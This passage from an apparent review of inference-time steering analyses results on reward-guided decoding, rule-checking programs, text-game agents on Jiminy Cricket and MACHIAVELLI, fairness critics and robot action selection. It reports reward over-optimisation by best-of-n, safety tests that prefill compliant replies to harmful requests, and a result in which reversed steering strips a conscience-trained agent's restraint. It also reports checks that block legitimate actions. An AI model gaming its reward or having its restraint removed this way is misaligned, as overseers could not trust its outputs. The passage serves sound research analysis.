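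*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) offers a more favourable view of ordinary reward models. It reports that, on 50 prompts, partial and final scores had a correlation of 0.51 after the first block of tokens and 0.97 after the third. The first figure matters most because early choices have the largest effect on the answer. Steering requires ranking different continuations of the same prompt, so these correlations may overstate the scorer's usefulness if they partly reflect differences between prompts.

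An accurate average may also be the wrong target, as the earlier example of a safe and a risky token showed. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, the only opening that can lead to the best answer leads equally often to a very bad one, so the average steers the model away from it. They instead design their scorer to rate a prefix by its best possible completion. This makes sense if later steering can reliably find the good ending, but otherwise such an opening leads to the bad answer half the time.

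### Why strong token-level steering garbles text

Single tokens often differ little in their effect on the final score, so a developer may need a high guidance strength s to get any result. A high s also magnifies the scorer's errors on tokens that make no sense in context. Suppose one candidate at each step would break the sentence, and the base model gives it a probability of 0.1%. If the scorer overrates it by 0.5, then at s = 10 its odds rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and its probability becomes 13%. Over twenty tokens, the chance of at least one such break rises from 2% to 94%. After a break, both models are working from text unlike anything the base model would normally write.

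Liu and colleagues observed something like this. Their token-level steering had the worst perplexity in the table, and in the chatbot experiment it lowered the average reward, which it was meant to raise, from 1.72 to 0.89. *SyRuP* (2026) limits the damage by reranking only tokens that are already plausible under the base model. This excludes the worst candidates, but the choice among the rest still depends on the scores of very short extensions.

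Choosing between blocks should keep the text within each block as fluent as usual, because the base model writes every candidate itself. It also gives the scorer more information, since two 30-token passages usually differ in content, while two tokens may differ only in phrasing. Blocks work even better when they end in sensible places. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) notes that stopping at an arbitrary token can lower the score of a good passage because its last word is incomplete.

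A block can still be fluent, highly rated and wrong, and a system that keeps only one block at a time can't return to a path it rejected. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead extends several unfinished answers in parallel and resamples them according to their scores. One variant looks ahead so that its choice of prefixes matches the intended distribution over finished answers.

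### Comparisons on newer models

The most useful comparison comes from *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, which tested several steering methods on the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same reward model. The researchers measured safety by starting the model's reply to a harmful request with a few compliant words and counting how often it continued to comply. They measured competence with MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and a helpfulness score from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used for steering.

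| Method | Level | Harmful replies | Helpfulness | Exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 54% | 8.03 | 44% |
| ARGS | Token | 43% | 8.12 | 51% |
| CBS | Block | 35% | 8.39 | 51% |
| CARDS | Block | 36% | 8.41 | 50% |
| Best of 64 | Whole answer | 34% | 8.67 | 53% |
| SEA | Gradient on logits | 42% | 7.34 | 50% |
| GGRO | Gradient, then block | 26% | 8.75 | 54% |

Both block methods were safer than the token method and about as accurate. SEA, which uses the reward model's gradient to change the logits directly, often wrote incoherent text and was less helpful than the base model. GGRO, the study's own method, uses the gradient only when the base model is uncertain about the next token. It uses the gradient to choose one token, has the base model continue from there, and keeps the best of a few such blocks. At the recommended setting, GGRO inserted about one token in ten.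 Removing the gradient from GGRO raised the share of harmful replies from 26% to 38%.

Steering raised both safety and exam accuracy in these tests, partly because the reward model gives higher scores to correct answers as well as harmless ones. A classifier that detects only harm couldn't be expected to improve exam results. The gains shrank with a smaller base model and a weaker reward model. In that setup, most methods reduced the share of harmful replies only from 68% to between 59% and 66%, and SEA cut exam accuracy from 40% to 31%.

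Best-of-n again over-optimised the reward. As the number of answers grew, the reward kept rising, but exam accuracy rose and then fell. GGRO's accuracy kept rising over the range tested, although it compared fewer than ten candidates at a time.

Einbinder and colleagues tested their token veto on three small open models. Their value classifier was a small network that took the base model's internal activations as input. They used a separate set of safe answers to choose a threshold at which the veto would alter no more than a chosen share of safe answers. The measured share stayed close to the target.

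On three sets of prompts, the veto raised the share of harmless answers from 84%, 76% and 86% to about 93% on all three, while the exponential product raised it to 91%, 80% and 89%. The veto did better in 14 of 15 comparisons, which included tests with and without random errors added to the scores. These results overstate the veto's advantage, because the product ran at the lowest of the five strengths tested, while the veto's settings allowed it to alter 45% to 85% of safe answers. Across all settings, the veto kept answers closer to the base model's than the product did, and its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was similar or somewhat better.

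In that study, Llama 3.1 8B both labelled the answers used to train the scorer and graded the steered answers for harmlessness and helpfulness. The judge was therefore not independent, and any mistake it made consistently would count as a success. A separate reward model rated overall quality, but that doesn't replace an outside check on harm.

*Toward Stable Value Alignment* (2026) guides a language model with a separately trained value module and checks the results with three outside judges: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama Guard 2. On 100 harmful requests, the judges rated 63% to 67% of the model's replies harmful without the module and 20% to 21% with it. The judges agreed closely, so the drop is unlikely to be due to the module exploiting the quirks of one judge. But they rated only harm, so a model that refused every request would have scored 0%.

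### Checking against written rules

If the constraint is a written rule, a program may be able to check it exactly, without a learned scorer. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote et al., 2026) applies such checks to models that write out long reasoning before they answer or use a tool.

A strong language model first turns a policy document, such as a telecom company's rules for support staff, into small checking programs. For some of these, it also writes a proof in Lean or another formal system that the program matches a precise statement of the rule. While the steered model works, a second process extracts the facts the programs need, such as which account will receive a refund. If a check fails, the system discards the text written since that point and inserts a message explaining the error. It checks any action that would change a record before running it. After five unsuccessful corrections, it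 gives no answer.

On simulated telecom support tasks, Qwen3-30B scored 32% without checking programs. Rules taken from the policy document raised the score to 42%. Adding rules that the researchers derived from the model's failures raised it to 71%, and adding a check that the model had done everything the customer asked raised it to 88%. The benchmark grades the final result and the actions taken, so grading doesn't depend on the checking programs. The final version used slightly fewer tokens than the unsteered model, probably because early corrections prevented wasted reasoning.

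The 42% figure is the best indication of what a policy document can achieve alone. Some later rules matched the benchmark more closely than the policy did. For example, the document allowed a top-up of at most 2 gigabytes of data, but the tasks required exactly 2. Even a program that follows its rule correctly may not do what the rule's author intended.

The same checks helped other models, raising GPT-5.4 Mini's score on the telecom tasks from 72% to 95%. GPT-5.4 gained less on a harder travel benchmark, going from 55% to 58%. Checking during the reasoning worked better than checking only the final answer. With the same programs and up to four attempts, checking during the reasoning reached 98% accuracy on maze problems and 77% on a programming benchmark, compared with 89% and 64% for checking only the final answer.

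Vague rules were harder to enforce. AgentSafetyBench, a set of tasks in which an agent can cause harm, describes faults such as using a tool before gathering the necessary information. Programs based on these descriptions raised the safety score, which a separate trained model assigned, from 49% to 58%. Checks specific to each request raised it to 72%. But the programs also blocked legitimate actions, and the agent became less helpful on tasks it could have completed safely.

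## Experiments with agents that play text games

In text games, researchers can measure both how well a steered agent plays, using the game's score, and how much harm it does, using human labels on its actions. Researchers have steered agents in such games in two studies. In one, the agent kept almost all of its skill but had very little to begin with. In the other, a more skilled agent with fixed weights lost about 80% of its lead over random play when it was steered enough to bring its violations down to the random level.

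### A ban on harmful commands

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test built from 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. The player types commands instead of choosing from a list. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every action that helps or harms someone. Each harm is rated from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3.

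An agent's immorality score is the sum of these degrees over one playthrough, counting only harm to others. Agents started each game from five places, ranging from the opening to 80% of the way through an expert's solution. Their completion score is the percentage of the remaining points they earned.

The agent uses the language model GPT-2 to propose commands and a second network to estimate the future reward, Q, of each one. Steering subtracts a penalty from any command that a moral classifier flags:

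$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)>\tau]$$

f(a) is the classifier's immorality score for command a, and the bracket equals one if that score exceeds the threshold τ and zero otherwise. The penalty γ is 10. Softmax exponentiates the reward estimates to get probabilities, so subtracting 10 divides a command's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which effectively vetoes the command.

The penalty applied both while the agent was learning and when it acted, so this isn't purely steering at inference time. An agent that learns under the penalty can look for other ways to earn the same points, whereas a frozen agent still estimates rewards as if it will be free to take the penalized actions later.

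The classifier was crude. It had learned from short descriptions of everyday behaviour, not from the games, and its only input was the command, turned into a sentence such as "I take the lamp", with no information about who owned the lamp. Given one harmful and one harmless command, it scored the harmful one higher 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers used the games' true labels to set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of harmless commands.

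The table adds retained competence, calculated from the reported completion scores.

| Agent | Immorality | Completion | Retained competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.75 | 0.88% | 0% |
| Unsteered | 3.13 | 3.68% | 100% |
| Penalty on flagged commands | 1.90 | 3.64% | 99% |
| Penalty in proportion to the score | 2.42 | 3.08% | 79% |
| Penalty using perfect labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 94% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% | – |

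Steering cut immorality by 39% and left completion almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that this kind of steering can improve behaviour without sacrificing performance. However, the agent had little performance to lose, because it completed under 4% of a game, only 2.8 percentage points more than random play.

At this level of play, the agent also seems to give up few points by avoiding harm. With perfect labels, it almost never harmed anyone and still kept 94% of its lead. A better player would face a harder choice between earning points and avoiding harm. The expert solutions avoid most needless harm, but 17% of their point-earning actions are immoral, and their total immorality is more than four times that of the unsteered agent.

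Just over half of the reduction in immorality came from two games: *Starcross*, where it fell from 10.76 to 1.47, and *Moonmist*, where it fell from 9.31 to 2.70. Across the other 23 games, it fell by about a quarter. The unsteered agent made no progress in *Starcross*, so the harm that the penalty prevented there had not helped the agent advance.

The paper's text reports a 64% reduction in immorality, but its table implies 39%. The larger figure probably comes from dividing the drop by the steered agent's score instead of the unsteered agent's, which gives about 65%. A second comparison fits this explanation. Replacing the moral classifier with one that estimates how pleasant a situation is reduced immorality from the most serious harms from 0.054 to 0.040, a 26% reduction that the paper reports as 34%. The paper also reports that immorality fell in 23 games, but its game-by-game results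 show 22.

The threshold mattered a good deal. Without it, the agent made less progress and did more harm than with a simple ban, which fits the earlier comparison between vetoes and exponential products. The penalty without a threshold is ten times the classifier's score, so two harmless commands that score 0.1 and 0.3 get penalties that differ by 2. That changes the odds between them by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7, though there is no moral reason to favor either.

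Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a conventional alternative, subtracting 0.5 from the agent's reward during training whenever it did something immoral. With perfect labels, this reduced immorality only to 1.26, compared with 0.13 for the ban. They point out that changing the reward has the advantage of responding to an action's consequences, whereas their ban judges the command before it is carried out.

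### Steering a finished agent

Mujtaba and colleagues ran the closest test so far of steering a policy with fixed weights. They used the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which has more than 572,000 scenes. From its 30 test games, they excluded two long ones to save training time, then picked ten that cover many kinds of harm. They trained a separate agent to collect points in each game, then froze its weights.

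Their harm classifiers, which read the scene as well as the action, were based on ModernBERT, a small language model that reads text but doesn't write it. The weighted average is

$$\pi(a)=(1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a)+\alpha\,P_{\text{harm}}(a),\qquad P_{\text{harm}}=\mathrm{softmax}(-C)$$

where C holds the classifier's raw scores for the harm in question, one for each available action. The minus sign gives the least harmful-looking action the highest probability.

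In the main experiment, each run steered against only one kind of harm. The next table shows violations of all kinds, averaged over those runs, on a scale where random play scores 100. Points are a percentage of those available in the game. The benchmark's creators trained the agent labelled "trained with a conscience" by penalising harmful actions, much as in the Jiminy Cricket study.

| Agent | Points | Retained competence | Violations |
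|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 29.67 | 100% | 162 |
| Steered, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 41% | 106 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 20% | 100 |
| Steered, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 6% | 96 |
| Classifier alone, α = 1 | 11.9 | 0% | 95 |
| Random | 11.98 | 0% | 100 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 89% | 106 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 6% | 82 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that violations fell by 62 points at α = 0.5. They conclude that their steered agents behave more ethically than the points-trained agent, the conscience-trained agent and agents run by a general language model. This is right if only violations are considered, though the margin over the conscience-trained and language-model agents is small.

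At α = 0.5, the agent commits as many violations as random play and keeps only a fifth of its lead in points over random play. The language model in the comparison was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, which scored 12.84 points, barely more than random play.

Steering compares less well with the conscience-trained agent. At α = 0.2, steering reduces violations to the same level, 106, but keeps 41% of the base policy's lead, while the trained agent keeps 89%. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that steering lowers the score and call this "a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behavior", but the trained agent's score shows that most of the loss was avoidable at this level of harm. The comparison isn't quite even, since the trained agent was penalized for several kinds of harm at once and learned each game under those penalties, but these are real advantages of training.

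Steering looks better if one counts only the harm that each run targeted.

| Targeted harm | Base policy | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Trained with a conscience | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 142 | 79 | 65 | 98 | 34 |
| Killing | 162 | 101 | 50 | 102 | 30 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 75 | 47 | 114 | 29 |
| Stealing | 134 | 93 | 71 | 105 | 43 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 100 | 90 | 121 | 23 |

Several of these figures are well below 100, so the classifiers carry useful information about their own kind of harm. But each row comes from a different set of runs, and no single agent achieved all these reductions. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered against two kinds of harm at once with equal weights, total violations were 97 and points fell to 14.1.

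Scores also vary widely between games, and the base policy's average score for killing is 162 with a standard deviation of 190. The reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant. For physical harm, the main results give 85 at α = 0.5 and 62 at α = 1, but the significance test lists 104 and 91 for what should be the same agents.

### Steering in the wrong direction

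A further experiment shows that little of the drop in total violations came from the classifiers' judgement. Mujtaba and colleagues used the same agent trained to score points, but reversed the sign in the formula so that each classifier pushed the agent towards the kind of harm it detects.

| α | Points, away from harm | Points, towards harm | Violations, away from harm | Violations, towards harm |
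|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 106 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 102 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 99 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 96 | 110 |

At α = 0.2, steering away from harm cut violations by 56 points, and steering towards harm cut them by 54. Almost all of the reduction therefore came from disturbing the policy, regardless of direction. The agent had probably learned to score through harmful actions, so interrupting them brought its violations closer to the level of a random agent. Violations are also totalled per playthrough, so an agent that accidentally ends the game early commits fewer of them.

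Here, steering did not raise total violations above the unsteered agent's level, although Mujtaba and colleagues describe the increase in harm as "less pronounced" than for the conscience-trained agent. The targeted kinds of violation mostly fell too. An agent steered towards killing killed less than the unsteered one at every weight tested. Only deception, spying and stealing rose above their unsteered levels, and only at α = 0.8.

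The direction of steering mattered for the targeted harm. At α = 0.8, deception was 71 when the classifier was used to discourage it and 159 when the classifier was reversed to encourage it. A fair estimate of the classifier's contribution would compare the steered agent with an equally disturbed one, such as the base policy averaged with random play at the same α. The study doesn't include that control, and the reversed runs are the nearest substitute.

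Giving up harmful actions that earn points can explain only a small part of the agent's losses, because it lost about as many points when steered towards harm as when steered away from it. The losses were nearly identical at α = 0.2. At α = 0.8, the agent lost 16.7 points in one direction and 15.3 in the other.

### Why averaging loses points

Taking a weighted average is equivalent to letting the classifier pick each move with probability α and the agent pick it otherwise. The classifier has no information about points, and when it picks every move it scores 11.9, the same as random play. So at α = 0.2, about one move in five is more or less random with respect to the game's goals. The agent has a 41% chance of picking four moves in a row and an 11% chance of picking ten, so it rarely completes a plan that depends on a long sequence of choices.

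When the classifier rates all actions equally, multiplying its probabilities by the agent's leaves the agent's policy unchanged, while averaging them weakens the agent's preferences. Suppose four actions are equally harmless, so the classifier gives each 25%, and the agent gives the best one 90%. Averaging with equal weights reduces the best action's probability to 57.5%, while multiplying and renormalizing leaves it at 90%. *Transferring Multiple Policies to Hotstart Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the product "policy intersection" and the sum "policy union".

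The formula's method of converting scores into probabilities makes the problem worse. A classifier's raw score is normally the logarithm of the odds that an action is harmful, so taking the softmax of the negative score weights each action by its odds of being harmless. If one action has a 1% chance of being deceptive and another has a 0.1% chance, their weights are 99 and 999. The classifier's half of the average then favours the second action by about ten to one, though both are very unlikely to be deceptive. Multiplying the agent's probabilities by the actions' chances of being honest, 0.99 and 0.999, would barely change its preference.

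Griffith and colleagues, whom Mujtaba and colleagues cite for their averaging rule, chose the product because it is the optimal way to combine independent sources. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, where a simulated teacher labelled the agent's moves "right" or "wrong", they also compared the product with control sharing, a rule much closer to averaging. Control sharing took the teacher's preferred action with a certain probability and otherwise let the agent choose. The product earned more reward than control sharing in all eight combinations of game and teacher quality, and control sharing did worse than having no teacher in three of them.

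These agents were still learning, and the handover probability faded over time, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a frozen agent. It does show the same weakness in a setting where the researchers could compare the rules. Their product also accounted for the teacher's reliability, which a fixed α does not. If labels are right 80% of the time, a single "right" label gives an action an 80% chance of being the best one, and if they are right 55% of the time, it gives a 55% chance.

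False alarms probably lowered the MACHIAVELLI agent's score as well. The classifiers' high average accuracy is misleading because harmful actions are rare. About 100 actions involve killing and nearly 20,000 do not, so a classifier that never flagged killing would be more than 99% accurate. The F1 score, which combines the share of harmful actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averages only 24%. The reported figures imply that about one in nine actions flagged as killing involved killing, and about one in sixteen flagged as stealing involved stealing.

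Mujtaba and colleagues accept false alarms in order to catch nearly 90% of harmful actions, and argue that the false alarms only make the agent more cautious. That is reasonable if harm is the only concern, but in a game a false alarm can also steer the agent away from a harmless action it needed.

### Scenes with no harmless option

The classifiers score one action at a time and don't account for where it leads, as a value classifier would. The oracle gives a sense of how much this matters, because it has perfect labels for the current scene but doesn't look ahead either. It still killed 30% as often as random play when set to avoid killing, and deceived 34% as often when set to avoid deception. Mujtaba and colleagues found scenes in which every available action involves a violation. A value classifier could steer the agent away from such scenes, but the study didn't test one.

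Some scenes instead offer a choice between harms. In one example from the study, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive. A classifier for killing scores the first action 1 and the second 0, so it correctly steers the agent away from killing the man, and the agent robs him.

Across the games, agents that killed less and sought less power tended to deceive and spy more, and vice versa. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to the games often presenting a milder violation as the alternative to a serious one. Other harms rose and fell together. For instance, steering against killing also reduced physical harm, partly because the benchmark counts every killing as physical harm.

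Substitution helps explain why total violations hardly fell below the random level even when the targeted harm halved. The total counts scenes in which the agent did something wrong, and a lie counts as much as a murder. Replacing a killing with a theft therefore leaves the total unchanged, although most people would call it a large improvement. The Jiminy Cricket score, which counts murder as 3 and theft as 2, would reflect part of that improvement.

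The oracle's total of 82 reflects the same limit. Perfect knowledge of one kind of harm removes most of that kind but does not stop the agent from committing the others. Steering with a separate classifier for each harm lets an operator choose which harms to prioritize, but any harm the operator leaves out can increase.

### Undoing a trained conscience

The same formula can remove restraint that an agent learned in training. Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience-trained agents towards one kind of harm at a time. At α = 0.8, deception rose from 98 to 162 and killing from 102 to 163, which matches or exceeds the levels of the agent trained only for points. Intended harm rose from 114 to 164.

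They present this as useful flexibility for cases where the trained values turn out to be wrong or a new setting calls for different ones. It also means that training offers little protection against someone who controls how the agent's outputs become actions. That person needs the agent's reward estimates and a classifier for the harm, but does not need to change the agent's weights.

The resulting agents were harmful but not skilful. Their score fell from 27.65 to 14.6 points, losing 83% of their lead over random play. An attacker who wanted a competent, harmful agent would have done better with the original agent trained to score points.

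The weakest classifier also failed in this direction. When it was used to increase unfairness in the conscience-trained agents, unfairness instead fell from 121 to between 104 and 119. The classifier was only 67% accurate, and nearly all its positive predictions were wrong.

Steering the trained agents further away from harm was not worthwhile. At α = 0.2, it lowered total violations only from 106 to 104 and reduced the score by more than nine points.

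### Fairness steering with a critic that looks ahead

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) steers frozen agents with a product and a critic that estimates future outcomes, which avoids two of the weaknesses above. Its games involve gathering resources and managing wildlife, not reading text, and the constraint is fairness instead of harm.

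Each agent had learned to maximise a total, such as the combined value of four crops, and usually did so by harvesting one and neglecting the rest. To measure fairness, the researchers sort the rewards from lowest to highest and give the lowest the largest weight:

$$W=\sum_i w_i\,u_{(i)},\qquad w_1>w_2>\dots>0$$

The fair choice then depends on what has already happened. Suppose the weights are 2 and 1, and two groups have received 10 and 2. One more unit for the poorer group gives 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, while one more for the richer group gives 2 × 2 + 11 = 15. If the groups had received 2 and 10 instead, the same two actions would swap places. A critic that saw only the current scene couldn't tell these cases apart, so Siddique and colleagues also give it the running totals, R:

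$$\pi'(a\mid s,R)\;\propto\;\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\lambda\,Q(s,R,a)}$$

Here Q estimates how much fairness-weighted reward will follow from an action, and λ is the guidance strength. The critic learned from recordings of the base policy in which about one move in ten was random. The table shows results for agents trained with PPO. Inequality is close to 1 when a single crop or resource supplies nearly everything, and 0 when all supply equal amounts.

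| Game | Agent | Total reward | Inequality | Reward from the most neglected resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting four crops | Base policy | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| | Steered | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| | Trained for fairness | 483 | 0.28 | 52 |
| Collecting in four rooms | Base policy | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| | Steered | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| | Trained for fairness | 280 | 0.29 | 57 |

Steering maintained or raised the total reward in both games. With agents trained by two other standard methods, it did so in three of four cases, and in the fourth the total fell by 4%. These results are far better than those on MACHIAVELLI, but only partly because of the product rule. The fairness measure is itself a weighted sum of the rewards the agent was trained to collect, so the critic has information about the task that a harm classifier lacks. Steering towards fairness can therefore correct mistakes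 in the base policy, which is probably why the harvest grew.

The gains in fairness are smaller than they appear from the inequality figures. In the harvest game, the steered agent still got 90% of its reward from one crop and almost nothing from the most neglected crop. Training for fairness raised that crop's yield to 52 but cut the total by almost a third. Training wasn't reliable either. With the other two methods, the most neglected resource stayed near zero in three of four cases and reached only 2.8 in the fourth.

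Steering did protect the worst-off species in the wildlife game, where the agent manages sea otters and the abalone they eat. The steered agents achieved the highest minimum population of any method. The result probably differs from that in the harvesting game because the wildlife agent doesn't have to depart as far from the base policy. It can switch from protecting one species to protecting the other in a single step. The harvesting agent may have to walk several squares in a direction the base policy seldom takes to reach a neglected crop, and the critic scores each step as if the base policy would then take over and turn back.

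## Experiments that choose among actions the policy proposes

A classifier can score every action in a text game, because the game lists them, but it can't score every movement a robot arm could make or every program a coding agent could write. When there are too many actions to score, researchers usually steer by selection, in which the base policy samples some actions and a scorer chooses among them. Most scorers in these experiments estimate how far an action advances the task. The results are therefore much better evidence about when selection makes a policy more capable than about whether it can make a policy obey a constraint.

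### What selection keeps and what it costs

When a scorer selects among the base policy's samples, every action is one the policy could have taken without it. Even a scorer that chooses at random does no harm, because a random pick from n samples follows the same distribution as a single sample. Nakamoto and colleagues checked this with a simulated robot that had to put an eggplant in a basket. The policy succeeded 49% of the time, both unsteered and with a random choice among its samples. A trained scorer raised success to 84%. When the same scorer chose among random movements instead, the robot never succeeded.

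This protection covers single actions but not sequences. Small shifts compound over many steps, as they do over the tokens of a text, so a robot can reach situations that the base policy almost never enters even if each movement is ordinary.

The main limitation is that the policy may not propose the right movement. If it produces that movement one time in a hundred, ten samples include it about 10% of the time, and fifty samples about 39%. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, Zhang and Shah (2026) call their method "fundamentally limited" by what the policy proposes. Their gains tended to be larger on tasks that were hard for the policy, perhaps because its samples varied more on those tasks and gave the scorer more distinct movements to choose between.

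### A value function that distrusts unfamiliar actions

V-GPS (Value-Guided Policy Steering; Nakamoto et al., 2024) was an early use of selection with general-purpose robot policies. It scores each proposed movement with a value function that also takes a camera image and a written instruction. The value function was trained on about 175,000 recorded demonstrations from two kinds of robot arm. The reward is −1 at every step of a recording except the last three, where it is 0, so a higher value means that the robot is expected to finish sooner.

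Demonstrations don't show what follows a movement that nobody made. If the value function happens to overrate such a movement, nothing in the data corrects the error, and the winner's curse makes selection likely to pick it. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore used a training method called Cal-QL, which adds a penalty to the usual Bellman training:

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\max(Q(s,a),\,Q^{\mu}(s,a))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

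Q is the estimated value, D is the set of recorded actions, π is a policy learned alongside the value function, and $Q^{\mu}$ is the value of a reference policy. Here α scales the penalty and is not a guidance strength. Training reduces the penalty by lowering the values of actions that π proposes and raising those of recorded actions. Because of the maximum, the penalty stops lowering a value once it falls to the reference level, so unfamiliar actions get conservative scores but not absurdly low ones.

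While the robot runs, V-GPS uses soft best-of-n, picking one of K sampled movements with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\beta}$, where Q is the movement's value and β is the temperature. If two movements have values of −10 and −11, the better one is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at β = 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. The policy's own probabilities affect the choice only through which movements it samples.

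Choosing the highest-scoring of 50 sampled actions at each step raised a real robot arm's successes over six tasks from 29 to 53 out of 120. The base policy often gripped slippery objects badly or let go too early or too late, and selection corrected many of these mistakes. Simulated experiments compared five policies on six tasks.

| Base policy | Unsteered success | With V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 27% | 34% |
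| Octo-base | 17% | 18% |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 2% | 18% |
| RT-1-X | 12% | 14% |
| OpenVLA | 24% | 27% |

These simulated results overstate the method's benefit, because Nakamoto and colleagues tried six combinations of K and β for each policy and reported the best. Reporting the best of six could alone account for gains of one to three points. Much of the improvement also came from the eggplant task. With Octo-small, success at putting a spoon on a towel fell from 52% to 46%.

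Cal-QL lowers the scores of actions that are not in the recorded data, and this mattered more as the number of samples grew. The next table compares it on the eggplant task with IQL, which learns from recorded actions without lowering the scores of others. Without steering, the policy succeeded 49% of the time.

| Samples per step | IQL | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
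| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With IQL, the robot performed worse with more than ten samples than with no steering. With Cal-QL, performance improved up to 50 samples but fell at 100, so cautious training delayed over-optimisation without preventing it. On a second task, picking up a can, performance did not clearly decline with either scorer.

Each training method also produces its own policy. Nakamoto and colleagues tested these policies on two of the tasks, and neither ever succeeded because both kept the gripper open. A scorer can therefore be good enough to choose among a skilled policy's movements even when the policy produced by the same training method fails.

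### How much depends on the scorer

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared scorers using the same policy and procedure. At each decision, the frozen policy proposed four short sequences of movements, each with a prediction of what the cameras would see, and the scorer picked the sequence that showed the most progress. On two tasks, putting bread in a basket and serving a steak with a spatula, the policy alone succeeded 67.5% of the time. An earlier scorer, Robometer, raised the success rate by 5 percentage points, and the new scorer, RynnValue, raised it by 12.5.

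Each of these figures comes from 40 trials (27, 29 and 32 successes), so chance could explain the differences. The two scorers came out in the same order in a larger test, on 976 recordings of robots they had not trained on. RynnValue's ranking of the attempts agreed with their true quality slightly better than Robometer's did (0.704 against 0.655, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

RynnValue learns to predict how many seconds remain until the task is done, using the timestamps of recorded videos. If the training frames are always in order, a model can infer the remaining time from a frame's position in the sequence without using the image. It would then predict steady progress even when the robot was failing. Shuffling the frames removes this shortcut, and without shuffling, agreement fell from 0.704 to 0.159.

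Stronger evidence on scorer quality comes from *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, 2026), which tests simulated household agents on two benchmarks, LangR (800 tasks) and EB-ALFRED (300 tasks). The agent chooses actions such as "pick up the apple", and the simulator handles the physical movement. In the paper's system, VEGAS, a small vision-language model samples 16 actions with written reasoning for each. A verifier then reasons about each action five times, answering yes or no each time, and VEGAS picks the action with the most yes answers.

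| Benchmark | Policy alone | Untrained verifier | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangR | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| EB-ALFRED | 44% | 44% | 49% |

The policy and both verifiers started from the same model, so the gain came from the verifier's training rather than the extra sampling. That training needed examples of mistakes, which the demonstrations lacked. Singhi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a failed version of each successful run, with errors such as fetching the wrong object or trying to pick something up before finding it. They also had o3 explain why each step was right or wrong.

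A verifier that read only the policy's written reasoning did as well on LangR as one that also saw the camera image, and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED. So on these benchmarks the verifier mostly caught faulty plans, since without the image it would have had little chance of noticing that the policy had misdescribed the scene.

The trained verifier also helped larger policies whose actions it had not been trained on, raising one with 72 billion parameters from 30% to 38% on EB-ALFRED. Not every scorer transfers so well. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a robot policy called π0 succeeded on 41.5% of attempts at four simulated tasks, but on only 7.5% when steered by RoboMonkey, a scorer trained on a different policy's actions. Kwok and colleagues think this is probably because π0 moves differently from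 the policy used to train RoboMonkey, and because π0 plans several movements at a time while RoboMonkey breaks up the plan by scoring them one by one. A developer who reuses a scorer therefore has to test it again with each new policy.

### What more samples buy

Kwok and colleagues also measured how good the best candidate becomes as the number of candidates k grows. They took 1,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, sampled movements for each, and looked at the one closest to what the demonstrator did. Its error e followed a power law:

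$$\log e\approx\log a+b\log k$$

The slope b is negative, so each doubling of k removes the same percentage of the error, which would be about 13% if b were −0.2. But this curve assumes an oracle that is given the right movement, whereas a real scorer has to identify it.

The benefit of sampling more actions levels off sooner with real scorers. Zhang and Shah had a vision-language model sketch a path for the gripper on the first camera image, then scored each candidate action by how closely it followed the path. Success levelled off beyond eight samples, while the computation needed for sampling kept growing in proportion to the number of samples.

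In the household tasks, with o3 as the judge, Singhi and colleagues found at least one correct action 68% of the time with two samples, 79% with four, and 89% with ten. If a task needed ten choices and a run failed whenever none of the ten samples was correct, at most about 31% of runs would succeed. The agents did much better than that, so they must often have recovered from such misses, or the misses must have clustered in a few hard tasks.

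Another approach is to make the candidates more varied by rephrasing the instruction, because robot policies react strongly to wording. Kwok and colleagues' system, CoVer-VLA, samples five movements for each of eight phrasings and scores all forty against the original instruction. They tested it with instructions deliberately worded to confuse the robot.

| System | Familiar scenes | Unfamiliar objects and clutter |
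|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 41.5% | 29.7% |
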